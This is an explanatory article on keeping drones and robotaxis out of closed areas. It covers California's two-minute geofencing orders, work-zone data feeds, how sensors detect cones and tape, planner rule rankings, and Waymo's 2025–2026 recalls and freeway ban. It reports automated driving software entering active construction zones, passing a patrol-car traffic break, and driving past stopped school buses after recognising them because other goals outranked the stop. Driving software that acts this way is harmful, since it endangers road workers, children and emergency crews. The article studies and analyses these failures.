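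On 9 January 2025, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, inside a temporary no-fly area around a wildfire. The collision is equally poor evidence against warnings, because hard limits were still DJI's policy until it announced the US change four days later. The pilot's lawyers said he had relied on the drone's geofencing and that it had failed. Temporary zones are difficult for any stored map, because the drone has to receive the new boundary before it takes off.

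European law is close to DJI's present policy. It requires "geo-awareness" in most of the common classes of consumer drone above the lightest. The pilot must be able to load current zone data, and the drone must warn the pilot of a possible breach and when its positioning is too poor for the function to work. The drone does not have to stop itself from entering a zone. If a manufacturer adds an automatic limit, it must not make the flight less safe, and the drone must tell the pilot when the limit takes effect.

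The rules are stricter for one class of drone intended for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which must be able to keep itself inside a volume programmed before take-off. This distinction seems sensible, because a pilot watching a small drone over a field can act on a warning, but a pilot several kilometres from the drone can't if the radio link fails.

### California's two-minute order

Robotaxis have no pilot to warn, so since 1 July 2026 California's emergency officials have been able to send geofencing messages to the company instead. The company's two minutes to direct its fleet are only one part of a message's journey, as an imaginary gas leak illustrates:

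| Time | Step | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Firefighters smell gas | None |
| 14:04 | Their officer asks the dispatcher for a closure | None |
| 14:06 | The dispatcher sends the location and an initial duration | None |
| 14:07 | The company receives the message | None |
| 14:09 | The company issues the direction to its fleet | Two minutes after receipt |
| 14:10 | The last car receives the direction | None |
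| 14:13 | The last car leaves the area | None |

Each of the other steps can take longer. The crew may be too busy to call, or the dispatcher may have several companies to notify. The statute, as published by FindLaw, lets officials use any commonly available means of communication, so the message could be an email, and the text doesn't specify whether the company has "received" an email that is still unread. An error in converting a street address into a polygon sends the whole fleet around the wrong street.

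Once an agency notifies a company that it wants to send such messages, the company has 30 business days to supply the information the agency needs. An agency that gave notice on the day the law took effect could not insist on a working channel until mid-August. Fire departments therefore need to give notice well before an emergency, and then send each company a test message.

The state's announcement could make crews at the scene overconfident. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that any vehicle already inside the zone must exit and that no others may enter, but the adopted rule guarantees neither. The announcement adds that a company whose vehicles violate the restriction may lose part or all of its permit, depending on the circumstances. Companies therefore have a strong reason to make their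 vehicles follow the order, but crews should still expect one or two vehicles in the zone.

The statute's two-minute duty also covers driverless trucks, but the deployment rules in Article 3.8 require only makers of vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) to certify that they can meet it.

### What happened when cities tried geofences

No public report seems to describe an emergency order under the new law, so the best evidence comes from planned events and from a voluntary scheme in Texas.

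On 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that the city had a traffic plan and a geofence in place. Robotaxis still stalled in traffic lanes, and some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks got stuck in the same congestion and took three to four hours to remove some of the cars. Waymo said unplanned road closures had contributed, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*.

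None of this shows that the cars crossed the geofence. They may have stayed outside it and got stuck there. If so, the problem was that the geofence kept cars off certain streets without ensuring that they had a clear route elsewhere. Unplanned closures make this worse, because a car's route around the zone may use a street that police have just closed.

In October the city restricted robotaxis again for Fleet Week, an annual naval festival, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that officials based the new limits on lessons from July. The rule was ambiguous as publicly described. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that robotaxis could not enter the area, but also describes the boundaries as applying to pick-ups and drop-offs. A car barred from picking up or dropping off passengers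 on a street might still be allowed to drive along it, and the two rules need different software.

During a power cut in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in some of the city's junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Officials could not at first reach Waymo, and according to CBS News they got through only after the mayor telephoned personally. Waymo accepted full responsibility for the communication gaps. The 30-second telephone line that California now requires should help, provided the telephone network still works during the emergency.

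Austin has no such law. When the city expects many emergency vehicles at an incident, it emails robotaxi companies and asks them to stay at least 1,000 feet away for at least an hour, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. After a mass shooting on Sixth Street, one Waymo stopped in the middle of the road and blocked an ambulance, and another froze among the pedestrians. Waymo said it now responds to major incidents with geofences that match or exceed the city's request.

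A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers a radius of 1,000 feet (about 305 metres) in 27 seconds, far less than the two minutes California allows. A larger circle would catch more of these cars but would also have more of them inside at the start, all trying to leave as the ambulances arrive.

Permanent geofences avoid the delay. Austin police told PERF, a police research organisation, that they had worked with companies to geofence hospitals, schools, and police, fire and ambulance stations. The company can check such a boundary before any car drives near it. But companies can't geofence a crash site in advance, and cars that miss an order must still handle the scene they find. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, warned companies about vehicles that had entered active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and cones, according to Axios' *Waymo called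 on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

Records may improve under a new California law that will require companies to report their response times to incidents and tell local authorities where their vehicles are during system-wide failures. The law takes effect only in July 2028, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. To judge the two-minute order, officials would also need to know when each message was sent, when each car received it and when the last car left.

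### Work zones that move

Roadworks are more predictable than fires, so a road agency can publish their details before crews put out the cones. In the United States, a federal specification called the Work Zone Data Exchange gives agencies a common format for this. An entry can record where a work zone begins and ends, which lanes it closes and when, and whether anyone has verified the position. A robotaxi company can load the feed into its maps and route its cars around the work zones. California's Article 3.8 requires companies to keep their maps up to date and to consider reliable public information "when appropriate", but it does not explicitly require them to use such feeds.

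KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 17 November 2026 after encounters with construction zones. Driverless cars need better information about such zones, but a feed contains only what someone has entered. Suppose the feed lists the right lane as closed from 22:00, but the crew arrives 40 minutes late. Cars that rely on the feed avoid an open lane for 40 minutes. The crew then starts the cones 300 metres before the planned point to give drivers more warning of a bend. If nobody reports the change, the feed shows those 300 metres as open, and a car at 65 miles per hour reaches the first cone about ten seconds before the listed start of the closure.

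Mobile work is harder still, because a line-painting truck moving at 8 kilometres per hour travels almost 670 metres between updates five minutes apart. Agencies can reduce the gap with equipment that reports its own position, such as an illuminated arrow board with a satellite receiver. The board starts reporting when the crew switches it on, so nobody has to remember to file a report. But it doesn't report where the cones are, and fitting a receiver to every cone wouldn't fully solve the problem. A freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so a position error of 3 metres can make a cone appear to be in the wrong lane.

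A feed can show a closure that has ended or miss one that is still in place. If it shows a closure, the car can slow down or change lanes early, which does little harm if the crew has already gone home. If it shows an open lane but the car's cameras detect cones across it, the car should treat the lane as closed.

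## Signs, cones and tape made for people

A self-driving car can let cones override its map only if it recognises them as a closure. This is often difficult because its sensors give it only some lidar echoes and a patch of coloured pixels.

### Tape, cones and gaps

Suppose police tape 7.5 centimetres wide hangs across a 10-metre street, and a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically and horizontally. At 30 metres, about 68 beams hit the tape per sweep on average. At 60 metres, about 17 do, because doubling the distance halves both the chance that a row of beams hits the tape and the number of beams in that row that hit it.

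A pedestrian at 60 metres returns about as many echoes as the tape, but they form a compact, upright cluster, while the tape's echoes are spread across the street with nothing above or below them. Designers often filter out thin, isolated echoes so that rain and blowing leaves don't make the car brake, and this filter can also remove the tape.

A camera with 30 pixels per degree shows the tape at 60 metres as a stripe two pixels high. If the letters on it are 5 centimetres tall and the software needs 10 pixels to read a letter, the car can read "police line" only within about 9 metres. At 25 miles per hour, with the braking and reaction time used earlier, the car needs about 22 metres to stop. To stop before the tape, it therefore has to decide from the stripe's colour and shape.

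Cones are easier to detect, but closing a lane takes a row of them with wide gaps between. US guidance on temporary traffic control ties the spacing to the speed limit. On a 65 mph freeway, cones may stand up to about 20 metres apart where the lane tapers away, and up to about 40 metres apart alongside the closed lane. Each cone is roughly 36 centimetres wide, so at the wider spacing they fill about 1% of the line. Software that detects only obstacles treats each gap, about eight car lengths, as clear road.

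To treat a row of cones as a continuous barrier, the software has to join them into a line, and somebody has to set the longest gap it will bridge. With a limit of 45 metres, it can recognise a freeway closure with cones 40 metres apart, but in a city it may join a cone at a manhole to another outside a café and treat an open junction as closed. A limit of 15 metres works in the city, but the software then treats the freeway closure as a series of small obstacles to steer between. The limit can vary with the type of road, but a passing lorry may still knock over a cone and leave an 80-metre gap in the freeway closure.

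A line of cones also has a closed side and an open side, but a straight line looks the same from both. A human driver identifies the open side from the taper, an illuminated arrow, parked machinery and the movement of other cars. Sometimes the cones lead traffic across a solid painted line into what is normally the oncoming lane. Software that ranks paint above cones would then stay in the lane where people are working.

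The layout of overnight roadworks can change from one night to the next. A crew can close the right lane on Monday, the left lane on Tuesday and an exit ramp on Wednesday, and reopen everything at five each morning. A map that a fleet of self-driving cars updates from Monday's drives is wrong by Tuesday evening. During the day, the crew may leave the cones stacked on the hard shoulder next to a folded sign. The cars have to ignore the cones and sign there, but obey them when the crew sets them out again a few hours later.

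### How well detectors find work zones

Most public driving datasets contain few work zones, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a dataset of them, called ROADWork, from images and videos of roadworks in US cities. In results published in 2025, detectors designed to find any object named in words did badly on work-zone equipment. Training on ROADWork raised average precision by 32.2 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding more of the objects and raising fewer false alarms.

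That large gain suggests that much of the problem was a shortage of examples. But the score counts objects in single images, while an owner wants to know how often a car fails to recognise a closure at any point on its approach. The failure rate per approach can be higher or lower than the rate per image. A car takes many images per second, and if it had an independent 50% chance of missing a cone in each, it would miss the cone in ten images in a row only about once in 1,000 approaches. In practice, a faded cone against an orange truck looks much the same in all ten, so the extra images help far less.

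The researchers also predicted where a car should steer through a work zone. When the software took account of the roadwork objects, 53.6% of its predicted goals were within half a degree of the right direction, about 10 percentage points more than when it did not. At a distance of 100 metres, an error of half a degree puts the goal 87 centimetres off. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a freeway lane has about 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so at that distance nearly half the goals would have put part of the car over the line.

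These results show that a car can detect every cone and still choose a path on the wrong side of them. They don't give a failure rate for Waymo or any other company, because a car corrects its steering as it gets closer to the cones, and a robotaxi has lidar and a detailed map as well as cameras.

### Models that read unfamiliar signs

A conventional classifier picks from categories its engineers defined, but road crews type new messages into portable boards, and a sign such as "exit 14 closed, use exit 15" may not be in any training set. Vision-language models, trained on images and text together, can in principle read such a sign and explain in a sentence what it requires.

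The general-purpose models in the ROADWork tests described work zones poorly. Training them on the dataset raised their scores by 36.7 points on SPICE, a measure that compares the objects, properties and relations in a description with those in descriptions by people. The models also described objects that weren't in the picture. Giving them a detector's list of the work-zone objects in the picture reduced this error and raised the scores by another 3.9 points.

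Small print was also hard to read, so the researchers detected each sign, cut it out and enlarged it before passing it to a program that reads text. That improved the reading score by 14.2 percentage points. The models tested are now old, and newer ones probably read better, but a better reading score doesn't always mean a safer car.

The reading score is based on the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the program's text, divided by the length of the text. If the sign reads "right lane closed" and the program outputs "left lane closed", four changes in 17 characters give a score of 76%, even though the error would send the car into the closed lane. The output "rigt lne clsed" would score higher, at 82%, and its meaning is still clear. A more useful test for boundaries would show a model pairs of pictures that differ in one decisive word and count how often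 its decision changes correctly.

A car that reads a sign correctly may still have to work out whether and where it applies. "Road closed to thru traffic" allows a taxi to enter if its passenger lives on the block, but not if it is taking a short cut. "Exit open" beside a row of cones means that cars may pass through one particular gap. A "ramp closed" sign may be visible from the main carriageway, where it doesn't apply.

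In December 2025 Waymo described a system in which a fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model handles rare situations that take more reasoning, such as a burning vehicle ahead. If the model takes two seconds longer than the half second allowed in the earlier calculation, a car at 65 miles per hour needs to see the sign from about 178 metres instead of 120. It is safer for the car to slow down while it waits.

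### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms if closures are rare. Suppose that one road segment in 10,000 is closed, and that the detector recognises 99% of closures and mistakes 0.1% of open segments for closed ones. Over a million segments, the numbers are:

| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | about 1,000 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 998,900 |

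The share of alarms that are real is

99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. If each segment is 100 metres long, a car at 65 miles per hour gets a false alarm roughly once an hour. It meets a real closure about every ten hours. A designer who makes the car brake hard at every alarm will have it braking hard on open freeway all day, with other drivers close behind.

Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but can also make the car miss more closures. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. If that lowers detection from 99% to 90%, the car misses ten closures per million segments instead of one.

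Adding a second cue can make the alarms more reliable. Suppose the car also looks for a sign or an arrow board, finds one at 90% of the real closures and wrongly detects one at 1% of the false alarms. Both cues are then detected at about 89 real closures and 10 open segments, so about 90% of the alarms with both cues are real. This assumes that the two detectors make different mistakes, but a maintenance truck carrying cones and a folded sign could fool both.

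A segment that a work-zone feed lists as closed is more likely to be closed than other segments, so an alarm there is more likely to be right. If half the listed segments really are closed, 99.9% of the same detector's alarms on them are correct. The car still can't ignore alarms on other segments, because the map won't keep it out of a closure that the feed doesn't list.

A car can respond in stages, but only if it gets the first alarm early enough. At 9% certainty, it can slow down, leave more room and check again, which delays it by a few seconds if the alarm is false. It can wait for stronger evidence before stopping or changing lanes.

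### Tape and flares at emergency scenes

Too few entries into emergency scenes have been documented well enough to calculate a rate. The two Cruise cars that drove through warning tape in San Francisco in March 2023 remain the clearest failure, because firefighters described both the tape and the cars' movement through it. A Waymo has also driven past flares in Los Angeles. A flare lying on the road is a few centimetres thick, so at 60 metres a lidar will usually miss it. At night a camera picks up a bright red point, which the software must distinguish from tail lights and their reflections.

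Two similar incidents reveal little about markers and don't belong in a count of marker failures. In late 2025, a Waymo took a passenger through an armed police standoff in Los Angeles, but officers had not yet closed off the area. That incident is still relevant to how cautious a car should be around police vehicles. In a London case, a person was driving the car manually, so the software did not decide where it went.

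### Thirteen freeway entries in spring 2026

The best-documented failures happened on freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the first of them. One car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more such events happened in the city on 19 April.

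The road agency had planned those closures, so a map could have kept the cars away even if they failed to recognise the sign. From 20 April Waymo's internal safety committee reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identify closures and respond to them.

On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure of an adjacent lane.

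Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that month when it drove through a construction zone with police behind it. He told CBS News that lanes were merging and disappearing as the car approached, that there were signs and lights, and that the car sped up (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It eventually left the freeway and entered a residential neighbourhood.

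Waymo attributed the defect to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The report doesn't specify which cause applied to each of the seven Bay Area entries. Training the software on more pictures of cones would help a car that fails to recognise a closure, but not one that recognises it and enters to avoid another hazard.

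The safety researcher Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, suggests that a car might enter the closed part of the road to get around backed-up traffic. That would fit the second cause, though Waymo's report doesn't identify the hazards. He also objects that Waymo had seven more entries in May, after restricting freeway driving in April and then making operational changes.

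Waymo decided on 8 June to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles, all those with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA dates the company's report to 12 June, and NHTSA published a version dated 17 June in which the remedy was still only a plan. The version of 2 July describes six changes, which deal with different parts of the problem:

| Change | What it can do |
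|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Correct a failure to interpret the marker |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other hazards | Correct the ranking |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a construction zone | Shorten the stopping distance and soften a crash |
| Better response to emergency vehicles in a possible construction zone | Help police or crews stop a car that is already inside |
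| Better identification of planned zones | Keep the car away from the marker altogether |
| More help from remote staff | Help get the car out |

The last four can reduce the danger even when the car misreads the cones. Slowing from 65 to 45 miles per hour, for instance, cuts the braking distance by more than half. But a car slows down only once it detects a possible construction zone. If it doesn't recognise the cones at all, it has to detect the zone from something else, such as a machine or a worker ahead.

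Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, and all its driverless-capable vehicles had it by 29 June. According to NHTSA, Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the restart on 29 July. Both can be right if Waymo first drove on freeways without public passengers and opened the rides to customers a month later, but neither source confirms this.

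### Eleven more in autumn

Vehicles kept entering closed lanes after the remedy. Waymo's second freeway recall, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). This recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems.

The two periods are hard to compare. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the daily rates were similar. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and opened freeway service in Austin in September, so its cars may have passed many more closures in autumn. The remedy could therefore have made each encounter safer even though the number of entries fell only slightly.

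California's DMV gave its own dates for two incidents. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November another tried to pass a California Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280. The three cars near Burlingame are easily confused with the three incidents that Waymo dated to 9 November, but the simplest way to reconcile the lists is to count the Burlingame cars among the eight earlier incidents, which leaves the total at 11. The DMV did not mention the 9 November incidents in its public statement, perhaps because they happened in another state or it did not yet know about them.

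Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says the three Burlingame entries happened on separate occasions, but the DMV treats them as one incident. If the DMV is right, three cars running the same software mishandled the same layout. Fixing that fault would then prevent all three entries, but the number of entries would be weak evidence of how many kinds of layout the software gets wrong.

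The traffic break was a different sort of closure, marked only by patrol cars, with no cones or tape. Police1 reported that officers were slowing traffic so that someone could clear debris. A human driver understands that nobody may pass, even when the next lane is briefly empty. Software that looks for a gap can mistake a patrol car for a slow vehicle that it should overtake.

According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The video in Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo's count of eight incidents runs up to the day of this traffic break, so it may include it, but overtaking a patrol car doesn't necessarily mean entering a closed lane.

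Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated vehicles can identify everything on the road and make sophisticated judgments about it, but often can't understand context. He also said that, according to the data, they are safer than human drivers.

### The ban and the second recall

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. It changed the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order became public on 17 November. The DMV will not lift the ban until Waymo has shown that its cars can recognise and safely handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and anything else they are meant to cope with on a freeway.

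Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets on 11 November, as Kelety reported, but continued freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel. The three incidents on 9 November suggest that those of 5 and 6 November weren't enough for the company to take its cars off the freeway.

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 over closed freeway lanes, and the next day it announced the recall together with a separate one over hand signals at intersections, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company attributed the closed-lane problem to "unusual circumstances" and had no software remedy for it when it filed the recall. The hand-signal recall followed a collision, and Waymo had finished an update for that problem on 6 November.

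Waymo still had no effective correction on 30 November, when Rivers reported that the interim remedy was to keep the taxis off freeways. The DMV's condition requires such a correction, so the California ban was presumably still in force then.

In effect, Waymo replaced markers that its cars misread with a geofence around the freeways. This is a sensible stopgap because freeways, unlike cones, have fixed locations. The cars can still encounter cones on city streets, where they have more time to react and can stop in a shorter distance. Avoiding freeways makes trips longer, and Koopman told The New York Times that airport trips would be affected most, as WPXI noted.

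### What Waymo's safety record can answer

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane events, and Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported none from those in April and May. But 24 entries are too few to show that entering is harmless. Even if each entry carried an independent 12% risk of a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24. Cars that entered the same closure on the same night faced similar conditions, so these entries are weaker evidence than 24 independent trials.

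The company also cites 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to Potter. Even if both figures are right, they are averages over all its driverless trips, few of which pass near a closed lane. The DMV was concerned about workers in the construction zones, who are separated from traffic only by cones.

People drive into work zones too. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, 60% of highway contractors reported at least one vehicle crash at their work zones in the previous year. Crashes in US work zones killed about 900 people in 2023, although many of these crashes were rear-end collisions in queued traffic rather than entries into a closed lane.

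Neither figure is a rate of entry. A person who drives between two cones, realises the mistake and drives out again appears in no crash survey, whereas Waymo can find the same mistake in its logs and may have to report it. Comparing its 24 reported entries with human crashes would therefore be unfair to Waymo. The comparison would also be biased in Waymo's favour, because it has only a few thousand cars, while millions of people drive on freeways.

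A fair comparison requires knowing how many closures each group encountered. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or roughly 3 million between 1 October and 9 November. If one trip in ten used a freeway and one in 100 of those met a closure, the cars would have encountered about 3,000 closures, and 11 entries would be a failure rate of about 0.4%. If only one freeway trip in 1,000 met a closure, the rate would be nearly 4%.

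To measure how often human drivers enter closures, a road agency could put cameras at a sample of sites and divide the number of entries by the number of vehicles that passed. It should separate drivers who misread the cones from those who drove in deliberately or were drunk, because a clearer layout would help only the first group. The cameras would also show whether robotaxis and people mistakenly enter through the same gaps, which a crew could then close with more cones.

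## When the machine sees the marker but overrides or forgets it

A car can recognise a closure and still drive in. Waymo's NHTSA filing on the spring freeway entries lists "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards as one possible cause. Two other Waymo recalls show more clearly how a car can pass a marker it has recognised. In one, cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again because the software prioritised another goal. In the other, a car stopped for a police officer and moved once it could no longer detect the officer.

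### The price of a crossing

The planner most often weighs a boundary by adding the penalty described earlier to a path's other penalties, then picking the path with the lowest total.

Suppose a taxi reaches police tape across a street. Crossing the tape costs 100 points, and each second of delay costs one point.

| Path | Tape crossings | Delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the tape | 1 | 0 s | 100 |
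| Detour in quiet traffic | 0 | 60 s | 60 |
| Detour at rush hour | 0 | 180 s | 180 |

The taxi takes the detour in quiet traffic but drives through the tape at rush hour, even though it has recognised the tape. In effect, the designer has treated crossing the tape as equivalent to a 100-second delay.

When rules are strictly ranked, the planner compares the paths on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. If not crossing the tape ranks above avoiding delay, the planner picks the detour whether it takes a minute or an hour. This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way.

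A designer could instead raise the penalty for crossing the tape. If no detour takes more than an hour, a penalty of 3,601 points per crossing always exceeds the penalty for the detour, and the sum gives the same answer as the strict order. But the taxi then also weighs that larger penalty against everything else on the list. If the penalty for scraping a parked car is 2,000 points, the taxi will scrape one to avoid crossing the tape.

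The high penalty also fails if the designer measures a crossing by its depth. At 3,601 points per metre, the penalty for going a centimetre past the tape is 36 points, so the taxi does it to save a minute. However high the penalty per metre, some intrusion is small enough to be worth it. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) note in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that equivalent weights exist only under special assumptions, and that weights depend heavily on the scenario and take a lot of tuning.

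Their own method keeps the strict order but packs it into a single number, which ordinary planning software can minimise. In decimal form, the designer could round the intrusion up to whole steps of 10 centimetres, cap the delay at 9,999 seconds, and calculate

cost = 10,000 × steps + seconds

One step then always outweighs any delay. The drawback is that intrusions of 11 and 19 centimetres count as equally bad.

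### Rulebooks

A real car has many more than two rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a developer of driverless cars, organised them into a rulebook, which is a set of rules with a ranking. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a path breaks it, where zero means full compliance.

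When a car has to break a rule, the way the violation is measured can affect how the car behaves afterward. If a speed-limit rule only records whether the car ever went too fast, slowing down doesn't reduce the violation, but it does limit the violation if the rule counts the seconds above the limit. A rule for a closed street could likewise count the seconds spent inside, so that a car that has to enter leaves quickly.

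A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes rules where one outranks the other (avoiding a collision comes before signalling a turn), rules of equal rank, and rules with no ranking between them, such as protecting property and protecting animals. A weighted sum gives all the rules equal rank, while a lexicographic order puts them in strict order. A designer can combine the two by weighting comfort and delay at the bottom and strictly ranking the rules above them.

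Ranking a car's rules in a strict order guarantees only that the car follows the order its designers chose. Censi and colleagues tried two rankings on a test car that had to pass a stationary vehicle. When keeping in lane outranked keeping clear of obstacles, the car planned a path that squeezed past within its lane. When they swapped the two rules, the planned path crossed the lane line to leave more room. Both rankings put a third rule at the top, against getting stuck behind an obstacle. That rule is sensible for a parked van, but it would send a car around police tape if the software treated the tape as an ordinary obstacle.

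Choosing that ranking is a lot of work. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, which makes 19,900 pairs that could conflict. They propose sorting the rules into a dozen ranked groups, which leaves 66 pairs of groups. They also argue that engineers shouldn't set the priorities for safety and liability alone, and that regulations should define them after a public debate.

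### When a strict order traps the car

A rule against crossing tape, however long the delay, may also trap a car in danger. Suppose the rule outranks all others, and a fire spreads to the side street where a taxi is waiting with a passenger. If every way out crosses tape, the taxi will stay where it is. Ranking human safety above the tape rule solves this only if the software counts smoke and heat as dangers, as well as collisions.

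A more ordinary problem arises when a lorry breaks down next to a solid line. If staying in lane always takes priority over making progress, a driverless taxi behind the lorry will wait until the lorry is moved. If the software instead combines the two goals in a weighted sum, the taxi would eventually cross the line, but it might also drive through police tape.

A car that plans only a few seconds ahead can also end up with no legal path. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a sign that restricts overtaking. Each short plan is legal until the car is close to the sign and has no room to finish overtaking or drop back. By then every path breaks a rule, and the car can only use the ranking to pick the least bad one.

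The usual reply to these objections is that designers should also list and rank the exceptions. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes a framework by Manas and Paschke with base rules and layers of exceptions above them. A monitoring program can use the framework to check whether an exception justified a violation. For police tape, the base rule is to stay out. One exception lets the car through when an officer directs it, and another lets it leave when staying would endanger someone. The second needs its own exception for cases where the way out crosses fire hoses or injured people.

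Ten yes-or-no conditions combine in 1,024 ways, and Halder and colleagues call listing every case cumbersome and often intractable. Ranking the rules takes much less work, because ranking ten rules settles every conflict among them. But *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, points out that different driving contexts call for different rankings, so some exceptions have to change the ranking itself.

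For a boundary that matters, a strict order with a short list of exceptions is still better than a weighted penalty for crossing it. The person who sets the boundary can read the list and notice that something is missing, but can't tell from a weight of 100 which traffic jam will make a taxi drive through the tape.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers must stop until the lights go off and the sign folds back. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for the signal, then drove on while it was still active.

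In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report a defect, Waymo explained why its cars sometimes passed school buses they had been yielding to. Its software has features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car out of the way, past the school bus.

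Those features were older than the fault. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and Waymo had deployed it broadly by mid-September. Waymo doesn't describe the change in detail, but it could have caused the fault if the new version sometimes predicted that a bus picking up children was about to pull out, when the bus was in fact staying put. A car stopped in front of the bus would then be treated as an obstruction, and the older feature would make it move. Neither part has to be faulty by itself, because making way for a bus is usually right, and a new prediction method can be better on average and still misjudge stopped school buses.

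The first event Waymo traced to this behaviour was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then carried on. In October its engineers investigated a rise in cars passing extended stop arms and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December it decided to recall the driving systems of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions and of 12 citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November.

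According to NHTSA, the car in the case that prompted its first investigation stopped, then steered right around the front corner of the bus and left across its front. It passed close to children who were getting off, then drove along the other side past the extended stop arm. That sequence fits the explanation in the recall but doesn't prove that the incident had the same cause.

Waymo says that after the fix, its software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for an active school bus. In a rulebook, this would mean ranking one rule above another, though Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its planner uses ranked rules, weights or something else. The change raises the problem of exceptions again, because the designer has to decide whether a car waiting for a school bus should creep aside when an ambulance comes up behind it.

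### Violations after the fix

Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district wanted the cars off the road while its buses were picking up and dropping off children. This would have prevented the encounters, so the cars would not have had to respond to a stop arm.

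The district had reported 19 violations by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, so at least seven of the 19 violations were not among them. Some of the rest may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause.

By late January the Austin count had reached 23, and Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Any Atlanta violations before the August release must have had another cause.

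Four more violations in Austin are too few to show how much the fix helped. If the first 19 occurred over 14 school weeks and the next four over five and a half, allowing for the holidays, the old rate would have produced about 7.5 in the later period. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would have been a 13% chance of four or fewer.

One violation after the fix had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings of the US crash investigators, reports that the car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were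 still out.

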